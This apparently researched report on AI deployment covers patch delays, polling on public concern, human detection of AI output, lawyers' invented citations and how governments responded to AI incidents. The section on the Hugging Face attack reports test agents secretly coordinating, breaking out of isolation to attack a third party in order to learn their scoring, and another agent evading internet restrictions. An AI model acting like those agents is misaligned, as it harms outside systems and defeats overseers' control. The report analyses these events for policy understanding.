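In the autumn, Anthropic reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, that could let an attacker take control of some machines without logging in. Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but Hackaday reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which supply Linux to many companies, were still preparing their own updates on 31 October. About 2.1 million servers were potentially reachable, and someone already seemed to be scanning the internet for vulnerable ones.

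Companies also need time to test an update after it arrives, because it can break other software. Testing commonly takes two to six weeks. Help Net Security reports Tuskira's estimate that three to five months pass between the private report of an open-source flaw and the installation of a fix at a large company. Tuskira, which sells help with this problem, calculated the figure from typical delays rather than measuring it.

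Microsoft's huge updates make this harder by giving security teams far more changes to test. Teams can cope by choosing what to install first. Tuskira gives the example of a company running 1,200 copies of the web server nginx when a critical flaw in it becomes public. Most of the copies are protected by another defence, can't be reached from the internet or don't use the affected feature, and only three need an emergency fix.

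Some users run old versions of software with flaws that the maintainers fixed years ago. Chainguard, which sells secure versions of open-source software, found that many of the flaws its own AI scans turned up were of this kind, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). The maintainers had never issued a public warning about these flaws, so security scanners didn't flag the old versions. Faster patching by maintainers doesn't help these users unless they upgrade.

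None of these counts shows whether break-ins decreased. Anthropic's only specific example of prevented harm is that Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Large software companies have reached the practice stage, but there is no good evidence yet that anyone has reached the effect stage.

### How long was the head start?

The head start has several reasonable end dates, because a model available only through a company's website is less useful to criminals than one they can download and modify.

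| End of the head start | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| General release of a model of the same class, with safeguards (Claude Fable 5) | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Open-weight models catch up, at Epoch AI's average lag | Early August | 4 months |
| Open-weight models catch up, at AISI's range of lags for cyber tasks | Early August to early November | 4 to 7 months |

GPT-5.5's results in AISI's tests showed that rival developers were close behind even before June. But both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 came with safeguards, and their developers could close the accounts of people who misused the models. Nine weeks is therefore a cautious estimate of when the buffer began to run out, and not every criminal had the same abilities as Anthropic's partners by then.

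The later dates are forecasts from past lags. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. For hacking tasks, the table uses the range of four to seven months from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Mythos Preview seems to have kept its lead for more than four months. The Decoder reported that in August, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, was still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing, so safeguards wouldn't offer much protection once such a model caught up.

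By Tuskira's estimate, large companies typically wouldn't install a fix until between July and September even for a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, which is after the general release of Fable 5 but probably before open-weight models caught up. Few flaws were reported that early. At least two-thirds of those Anthropic had reported by November reached maintainers after 22 May, and companies might not install a fix for one reported in October until early 2027. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed its 271 flaws within the first seven weeks.

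Many flaws also remain to be found. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel for ten days and produced 948 working methods for turning limited access to a computer into full control, for about $1.2 million, according to Hackaday. Other developers worked quickly, patching more than 100 flaws of the same kind during those ten days. But six months after the head start began, the kernel, one of the most closely examined programs in the world, still had hundreds of flaws that an AI model could exploit for about $1,300 each.

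## Did the public become better prepared, or only more used to AI?

Most of the evidence from the United States, where pollsters have asked about AI repeatedly, suggests that the public became neither better prepared for AI nor more at ease with it. Americans use AI much more than they did in 2023 and worry about it at least as much, but there is little sign that they have become better at recognising its output or catching its mistakes.

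If people had only got used to AI, they would have become less alarmed as they encountered more of it, but would take the same precautions as before. Better-prepared people would check AI's answers more, spot fakes more reliably and follow sensible rules, however worried they were. People can also become more worried without becoming more competent.

### Did people worry less?

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The percentages below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The 2021 question was worded slightly differently.

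| Survey | Sample | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was two weeks old. Concern has barely changed since, although the models improved greatly and the share of adults using chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

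Although the total held steady, the trend differed by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years, while among younger adults it kept rising, reaching 55% in 2026. Young people also use AI the most. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll of 1,001 voters from December 2025, those under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month. So worry has recently grown most in the age group that uses AI most, which is the opposite of what one would expect if people were getting used to it.

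Americans seemed to be getting used to AI between 2023 and 2025, but their concern then rose again. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Worry can also rise without any change in people's own lives. In two Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55% (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). But the share who said AI affected their daily life "a lot" stayed at 21% (Quinnipiac, 2026).

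The pattern outside the United States seems similar, at least in the early years. In Ipsos polls of roughly 20,000 people in around 30 countries, the average share who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in the 2022 report to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024. Weekly use of generative AI kept growing, from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to surveys by Oxford's Reuters Institute that each covered about 12,000 people in six countries.

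Although concern stayed level in Pew's surveys, people may still have become habituated in a subtler way. If AI became more dangerous after 2023, they now react less to a given amount of danger. Pew's question also measures intensity poorly, since somebody who was mildly concerned in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Fox News did ask about intensity, and 63% of voters were extremely or very worried in December 2025, up seven points in two years, which makes it hard to argue that concern had become less intense.

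### Worry, support for regulation and priorities

Large majorities want the government to act. In May 2026, 77% of 1,002 voters called AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten thought keeping it under human control should be a high priority for the government. The 2,051 adults surveyed in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) generally preferred to slow development down. Very few wanted to stop it altogether, partly because most thought America had to develop AI faster than China.

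Concern about AI had risen fastest among young people, but voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to call regulation urgent (69% against 84%), so support for regulation doesn't simply follow worry.

These polls also don't make people rank issues, so somebody can call AI regulation urgent without putting it ahead of anything else. Gallup measures priorities better with an open question about the country's most important problem. Up to 2025, about 1% of Americans or fewer named AI or technology, far fewer than named the economy or immigration. A politician could reasonably have concluded that most people wanted AI rules but few would base their vote on them.

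Voters also did not become more confident that the government could regulate AI properly. In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 voters had little or no confidence in its ability to do so, about the same as in 2023, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026).

### Can people recognise what AI makes?

In a typical detection experiment, people see or hear a mix of real and AI-made items and say which is which, so guessing would be right about half the time. *As good as chance*, a 2024 analysis of 56 papers on deepfakes, found that people did about as well as if they had guessed. People do no better with text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people trying to identify AI-written personal profiles were right 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

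Some people are much better at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to judge whether people or AI had written each of 300 articles. Five of the readers often used language models for their own writing but had no special training. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article. A vote of five is more accurate than one reader, but five people guessing at random would still have got about half the articles wrong.

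*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that seeing more mixed human and AI content online doesn't make people better at detecting AI text, and may even make it seem more human. Using AI may teach people to recognise it, in which case the public should improve as use spreads. The likely reason for the difference is feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for drafts every day knows which text the machine wrote, whereas someone scrolling through social media rarely finds out. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, found that Czech speakers learned to tell human and AI text apart when told after each attempt whether they were right. Many had started with false ideas, such as that AI always writes stiffly.

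Training can also help people spot AI-generated pictures. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five image generators and taught them to look for flaws such as malformed teeth or hair that merges with the skin. Accuracy improved for most generators, and hadn't declined significantly five months later among the 342 people who came back. The third who dropped out may have been less interested and forgotten more. Newer generators weren't always harder to spot, so better models won't necessarily make such training useless. But few people have had any, and lessons about one generator's mistakes may not apply to the next.

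A study of voices comes closest to showing how ordinary people's skill has changed. ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026) describes research by Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, in which 1,768 people made over 35,000 judgements:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake voices correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real voices correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |

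Suppose you get 100 voice messages and ten are fake. At the 2021 rates, you would catch about seven of the fakes and wrongly suspect 25 of the real messages. At the 2026 rates, you would still catch about seven but wrongly suspect 32. People had become more suspicious without catching more fakes. The fakes had improved, so catching as many as before may reflect some gain in skill, but people could have done that just by calling more voices fake. ValidSoft sells voice verification technology, so it has an interest in people doubting their ability to recognize fakes, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) gives a similar range of accuracy from other experiments, about 60% to 73%.

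*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people who had used generative AI more were better at recognising fake videos. But someone who called every video fake would recognise every fake, so we also need to know how often experienced users mistake real videos for fakes.

### Do people rely on AI too much?

Most people who read a chatbot's answer asked for it themselves, so they already know where it came from, but they need to be able to tell when it is wrong. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but this is weak evidence that they can recognize wrong answers.

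Actual tests of AI literacy are rarer, and hardly any have been repeated. In December 2022, Pew asked Americans six questions about which everyday products used AI, such as a fitness tracker that analyses exercise, and 30% answered all six correctly. That is a useful baseline, but the questions didn't test whether people could judge a chatbot's output, such as legal advice.

People's opinions of their own AI skills can be misleading. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had people use ChatGPT to help solve logic problems from a law-school entrance exam. Participants scored higher than people usually do without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points out of 20. Those with higher scores on an AI-literacy questionnaire judged their own performance less accurately.

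Using AI can also make people worse at working without it. In a 2026 study by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues, quoted in misaligned bits' newsletter issue *Retracted*, AI help improved people's results at first, but they then did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. Flattery makes mistakes harder to notice, because users may mistake a model's approval for an independent check. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving someone, according to misaligned bits' *Flatter Me*.

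These experiments show that people are vulnerable to over-reliance on AI, but they don't measure whether it has become more common since 2022. People are still cautious about some uses. Only 10% of adults in AP-NORC's poll had used AI, or planned to use it, to decide how to vote in the 2026 elections.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers should be among the best-prepared users of AI, because they have a professional duty to be accurate, can look up any case they cite, and had an early and famous warning.

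In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on 22 June 2023. The programmer Simon Willison later recalled hoping that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but by May 2025 there were 116 known cases of it (Willison, 2025).

That count came from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. The later figures below come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) and Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data.

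| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 27 March 2026 | 1,174 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, who often don't know that chatbots invent cases and can't afford the databases lawyers use, as *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains. Their numbers are weak evidence of whether professionals learned from the New York case. But by Vaquill's count, the American entries involving lawyers also rose, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026.

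This doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with AI. The database is also incomplete, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out. Judges and opponents miss many false citations, judges don't always mention the ones they find, and most state trial courts' decisions are hard to search. The known cases are "a drop in the ocean" compared with all the lawsuits filed in America each year, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026).

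New users alone can't explain the 15-fold rise from 2024 to 2025. About 30% of lawyers in an American Bar Association survey said they used AI in 2024, so even if all the others had started in 2025, the number of users would have only slightly more than tripled. The rest of the rise must come from some mix of heavier use, worse checking, and judges and opponents looking harder for false citations. I suspect the closer scrutiny matters a lot, because courts had learned what to look for.

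The database has grown by a fairly steady five cases a day throughout 2026. If lawyers and litigants were using AI more and more, the steady rate could mean that a smaller share of their filings contained invented material, or that judges had tired of writing about the problem.

Lawyers still need to check AI answers, even from better tools. In tests cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), commercial legal research systems gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counts 933 matters in Charlotin's database in which someone cited a real case for something it didn't support. A lawyer who only confirms that the case exists will miss this mistake.

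Courts and bar associations have made rules. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI use, some banning AI-written filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose them. Demir reports that California requires its courts to have AI policies. Penalties have become harsher because some judges found that lighter ones didn't deter anyone, but the median monetary penalty in American cases involving lawyers is still only $3,000.

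Two legal cases from 2026 show that people can fail to check AI-assisted work even when they know the risk. In Louisiana, a law clerk noticed invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse". In a California dog custody dispute, one lawyer cited two invented cases, the opposing firm copied them into its own papers, and a judge signed an order that included them.

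On the report's four-stage scale, the legal profession has noticed the problem and adopted rules. Many lawyers presumably check their citations now, but almost all the evidence comes from lawyers who didn't.

### Habituation and near misses

In psychology experiments, an animal that has stopped startling at a repeated sound usually startles again after a rest, and a strong new stimulus can restore the response immediately. Animals habituate faster when the stimulus is weak and frequent, and may not habituate if it is very intense.

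Habituation fits computer warnings well, since people click through the tenth identical box without reading it. A chatbot's standing warning that it can make mistakes is similar, so users may well stop noticing it. Habituation fits AI releases less well because they aren't identical and most people don't notice each one. Opinions about AI also differ from startle responses, since an argument or a friend's job loss can change them. The polls show no lasting decline for habituation to explain.

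In a study of near misses, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, decision researchers at Georgetown University, had people judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one whose mission failed.

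In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm. They all knew that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms. Three-quarters of that half chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. They didn't dispute the 40%, but knowing that the rover had survived before made them worry less about it.

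In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people take more precautions after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen.

Unchecked AI answers are much like the rover's earlier storms. A lawyer who files ten AI-assisted briefs without checking them, and hears no complaint, may feel safer filing the eleventh even though the error rate is the same. The Louisiana lawyer had a clear near miss when his clerk caught the first false quotations, but he seems to have treated the problem as solved. This false sense of safety is a plausible reason why years of warnings haven't stopped these mistakes, though one case can't establish it. Researchers could test whether people check AI answers less after a run of correct ones.

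The near-miss idea is harder to apply to whole societies. An uneventful release is a near miss only if it could have gone badly wrong and luck prevented it. If the model was never capable of serious harm, people who relax afterwards have made no mistake.

### When calm is the right response

OpenAI's leaders have often remarked on how little people react to AI milestones. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that when computers passed the popular version of this test, the moment "went whooshing by" and daily life carried on. The company expected rapid progress over the next few years but thought day-to-day life would still feel "surprisingly constant".

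Altman made a similar prediction about AGI in an interview that autumn, according to Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we’re ready*. He thought people and societies were much more adaptable than anyone had expected. He also said that the lack of a giant, frightening harm so far didn't mean one would never happen.

But the lack of upheaval is weak evidence that society is adaptable. OpenAI itself gave another explanation, that ways of life have a lot of inertia and the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it is "immense". If most people use a powerful system only as a better search engine, their lives stay the same because they haven't yet encountered most of what it can do.

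People can have good reason to worry less about AI when a predicted harm does not occur, as with election deepfakes in 2024. Before that year's elections, many commentators expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, but no clear evidence that they affected the results.

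How much calmer we should become depends on whether the harm could have appeared already. Suppose you think there is an even chance that major AI releases are dangerous, with a 10% risk of a visible disaster each time, or nearly safe, with a 0.1% risk. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the leading model up to the summer of 2026. If all 17 releases passed without a disaster, the probability that releases are dangerous should fall from 50% to about 15%:

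0.5 × 0.9^17 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9^17 + 0.5 × 0.999^17) ≈ 0.15

Suppose instead that the dangerous kind of release becomes dangerous only once models can do something new, such as run a large cyberattack without human help. Both theories then predict that the earlier releases would be quiet, so the 17 quiet releases don't favor either theory, and the probability stays at 50%.

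## Did institutions respond to gradual exposure or to shocks?

Institutions responded to both. Scandals led, sometimes very quickly, to narrow rules against harms such as fake phone calls and sexual images. The broader AI laws mostly came from ordinary drafting over months or years, with no disaster to speed them up. The most alarming event so far, an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, had led to no new law by the start of December.

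OpenAI expects people to learn from iterative deployment through a steady series of small steps. But if governments act only after something goes wrong, gradual releases help mainly by making it likely that the first failures are small.

### Three theories of why governments act

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Birkland was more cautious in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), arguing that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but doesn't create new policies by itself and may change nothing. For example, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but conservatives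 had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks started work only after the law had passed.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why policy usually changes little and then changes a great deal. Governments can't consider everything at once, so they leave most issues to small communities of specialists. A single interest that dominates one of these communities has what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), such a monopoly controls how people define the issue and who gets a say in it. Policy barely changes until outsiders start paying attention, which attracts more attention.

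Policy can change suddenly without a dramatic cause. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare it to a sandpile on which grains dropped one at a time cause occasional landslides, some of them huge. Their example is American crime policy in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all rose together. Federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

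*Current Trends in Multiple Streams Research*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises John Kingdon's 1984 theory as three separate streams of problems, policies and politics, which occasionally come together in a brief "policy window". Attention can shift to a problem overnight, but a workable solution may take years to win acceptance. Kingdon wrote that by the time the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch" (quoted in Cairney, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, 2018).

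On this view, gradual exposure to AI leads institutions to prepare plans, and a shock gets those plans approved. Suppose a council engineer has had unused plans for a pedestrian crossing for three years. A car hits a child, and the council approves the crossing within a month. Without the plans, the council would probably have held an angry meeting and done nothing more.

### Six events and what followed

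The table shows how many days passed from the event, or from the date it became public, until a government issued a rule, signed it or brought it into force.

| Event | Early official response | Binding rule | Days between | Breadth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls with a cloned Biden voice, 21 January 2024 | New Hampshire investigation, 22 January | US telecoms regulator's ruling, 8 February 2024 | 18 | One kind of phone call, under an existing law |
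| Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, 25 January 2024 | Senate bill, 30 January | Take It Down Act, 19 May 2025 | 480 | Intimate images published without consent, real or fake |
| First lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, 22 October 2024 | Texas investigation, December 2024 | California's SB 243, 13 October 2025 | 356 | Companion chatbots in one state |
| Grok's sexualised images, about 1 January 2026 | European Commission investigation, January | EU ban, in force July 2026 | about 205 | One use of AI, across the EU |
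| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | British test results, April | None by 1 December | – | – |
| Attack on Hugging Face, public from 16 July 2026 | Senate inquiry, early September | None by 1 December; voluntary accord on 29 September | 75 to the accord | Broad, but nobody can enforce it |

The lags depend heavily on which event we count from. People had been making sexual deepfakes since 2017, so we could just as easily say that law took more than seven years.

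### The fake Biden calls

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of people received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, announced 18 days after the calls that existing restrictions on calls with "artificial" voices also cover voices made with AI.

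The FCC was unusually well prepared. It had begun an inquiry into AI in November 2023, two months before the New Hampshire robocalls, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA* (2024). Some respondents to the inquiry asked the FCC for the ruling it later made. But the inquiry wasn't a formal proposal for new rules, so the FCC could only clarify its existing ones.

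The Biden calls probably determined the timing, since the chairwoman announced the plan ten days after them, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*. But the ruling doesn't mention the calls, and *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024) lists several fakes, including Tom Hanks selling dental plans and a video of Taylor Swift. The FCC may have been responding to several small cases as much as to one large one.

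*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that automated calls with AI voices remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, though many headlines reported that the FCC had made them illegal. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, but for faking the caller's number, which an older law already prohibited. In August 2024 it proposed more specific rules on AI calls in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024).

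### Sexual deepfakes, from schools to Grok

Virginia and California passed laws against sexual deepfakes in 2019, when making a convincing one still took some skill and most victims were famous women. By October 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey could make fake nude pictures of their classmates with an app. Fake images of Taylor Swift reached millions of people in January 2024.

Within a week of the Swift images, senators proposed letting victims sue. A different bill, the Take It Down Act, became law first. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and one of the Texas girls was its best-known advocate. The Senate passed it that December, but the House didn't vote before the session ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. Melania Trump campaigned for it in March 2025, and the House approved it 409 to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate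 images of someone without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process.

The slow spread of the technology mattered because it changed who the victims were. Members of Congress could ignore a problem confined to celebrities and obscure websites more easily than they could ignore a 15-year-old from Texas. Although the Swift scandal drew far more attention, the school cases probably did more to get this law passed.

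Europe's ban came faster, as an addition to a bill already in progress. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act. Around the start of 2026, users of X had its chatbot Grok undress women and children in photographs. During negotiations on the Omnibus, Parliament and the member states added a ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026.

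Kingdon's theory fits this well, except that nobody had a finished ban waiting. Legislators attached the ban to a bill they were already considering. The resulting law gave Europeans protection against the harm that had been in the news, but it postponed the rules for AI in recruitment and credit, where harms are less visible.

### Chatbots and teenage suicide

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. She argued that one of them had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots. In August 2025, as the legislature was finishing work on the bill, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death.

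The deaths led California's legislature to pass both SB 243 and a stricter bill, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter bill the same day. SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours by default, to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine.

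The companies changed their products around the time of the law. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI went further than the law required that November by stopping open-ended conversations for under-18s. The lawsuits and bad publicity may well have mattered more to them than a law that hadn't yet taken effect.

### A warning without victims

The UK AI Security Institute published its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability in the same month that Anthropic announced the model. But almost eight months later, no government had adopted a binding rule because of the model.

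Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Mythos Preview raised the prospect of future harm but had no known victims. Anthropic had already restricted access to it, which left regulators with little to forbid. Most of the response came from software companies, which patched their products.

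If gradual exposure works as OpenAI hopes, governments should act at moments like this, when they can see the danger before most criminals have the tool. Britain's institute did its job, but legislators didn't treat its findings as urgent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, each supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's investigation, published that August, the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

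OpenAI itself reacted most clearly. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. But it took these steps partly because it was worried about how good its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at hacking.

On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI announced a much wider pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kingdon thought that a second disaster soon after the first can make people see a trend in what they might have dismissed as a fluke, and OpenAI responded more strongly the second time. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks later.

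Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September. The inquiry was about the breach, so the breach clearly prompted it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If that is right, the attack didn't prompt the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about.

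People have overestimated the effect of a shock before. Baumgartner and Jones, cited by Birkland, found that political support for nuclear power in the United States had collapsed by 1974. Many Americans still believe that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant destroyed the industry, but the accident was only the most memorable event during the decline.

### The White House Accord and the channel to China

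On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company should:

- monitor what its models can do, including in hacking and in biological and chemical threats;
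- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator;
- give a committee of independent board members responsibility for the whole system.

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord includes a request that companies make sure their AI systems don't hack or enter other systems unintentionally, which would be hard to explain without the summer's incidents. Trump had rejected calls for AI guardrails only two weeks before, according to Axios. The attack probably helped make at least a voluntary agreement more attractive to him since then, along with Dario Amodei's public call for outside evaluators and OpenAI's second incident.

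But little in the accord was new. In July 2023, without a disaster to prompt them, seven companies had promised the Biden White House that they would let outside experts test their models. California's vetoed bill of 2024 would have required annual audits. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the seven companies, didn't sign the new accord, although Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the White House meeting. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories did agree to develop common standards, which could later become law.

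Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents helped bring this about, but the summit also dealt with trade, and the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Within a week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president was much cooler toward cooperation, so it is too early to call the channel a lasting change.

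### Laws without a shock, and shocks without a law

Several of the most important AI laws began without a scandal. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, after years of consultation. China's rules on AI-generated images, audio and text also predate ChatGPT. California's SB 53 grew out of the debate over a bill Newsom had vetoed and an expert report he then commissioned. These laws cover far more than any of the rules in the table.

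The EU's duties for general-purpose models are harder to classify, because Parliament's committees agreed on them only after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was one step in a gradual series of releases, but it surprised most people. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had been available to developers since 2020 and had received much less political attention. If ChatGPT counts as a shock, the most influential shock of the period injured nobody and was a product launch.

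Three other shocks made headlines around the world but led to very little, and none became the basis of a major AI law. A fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

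A closer comparison is the 2023 suicide of a Belgian man who had talked with a chatbot for weeks. Officials expressed concern, but Belgium didn't pass a law like California's. He was an adult, his family didn't take the company to court, and far fewer people used such chatbots then. Any of these differences could explain why the later deaths had more effect.

### The problem of forgotten shocks

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that high-profile incidents drove changes in AI policy, and cites three cases in which policy changed. It may be right about all three, but anyone who starts with laws and looks for the events behind them will conclude that shocks are powerful. We would also need to know how many similar incidents led to no policy change.

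*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found 1,123 relevant incidents between 2020 and 2026 in a public database of AI failures, which allows a rough estimate of how often incidents lead to binding rules. Four of the events in the table led to one. Even ten times that number would be less than 4% of the total. Most of the 1,123 incidents were too minor to change a law, so the percentage for serious shocks must be higher, but nobody has a good list of those. The database also contains only incidents that became public.

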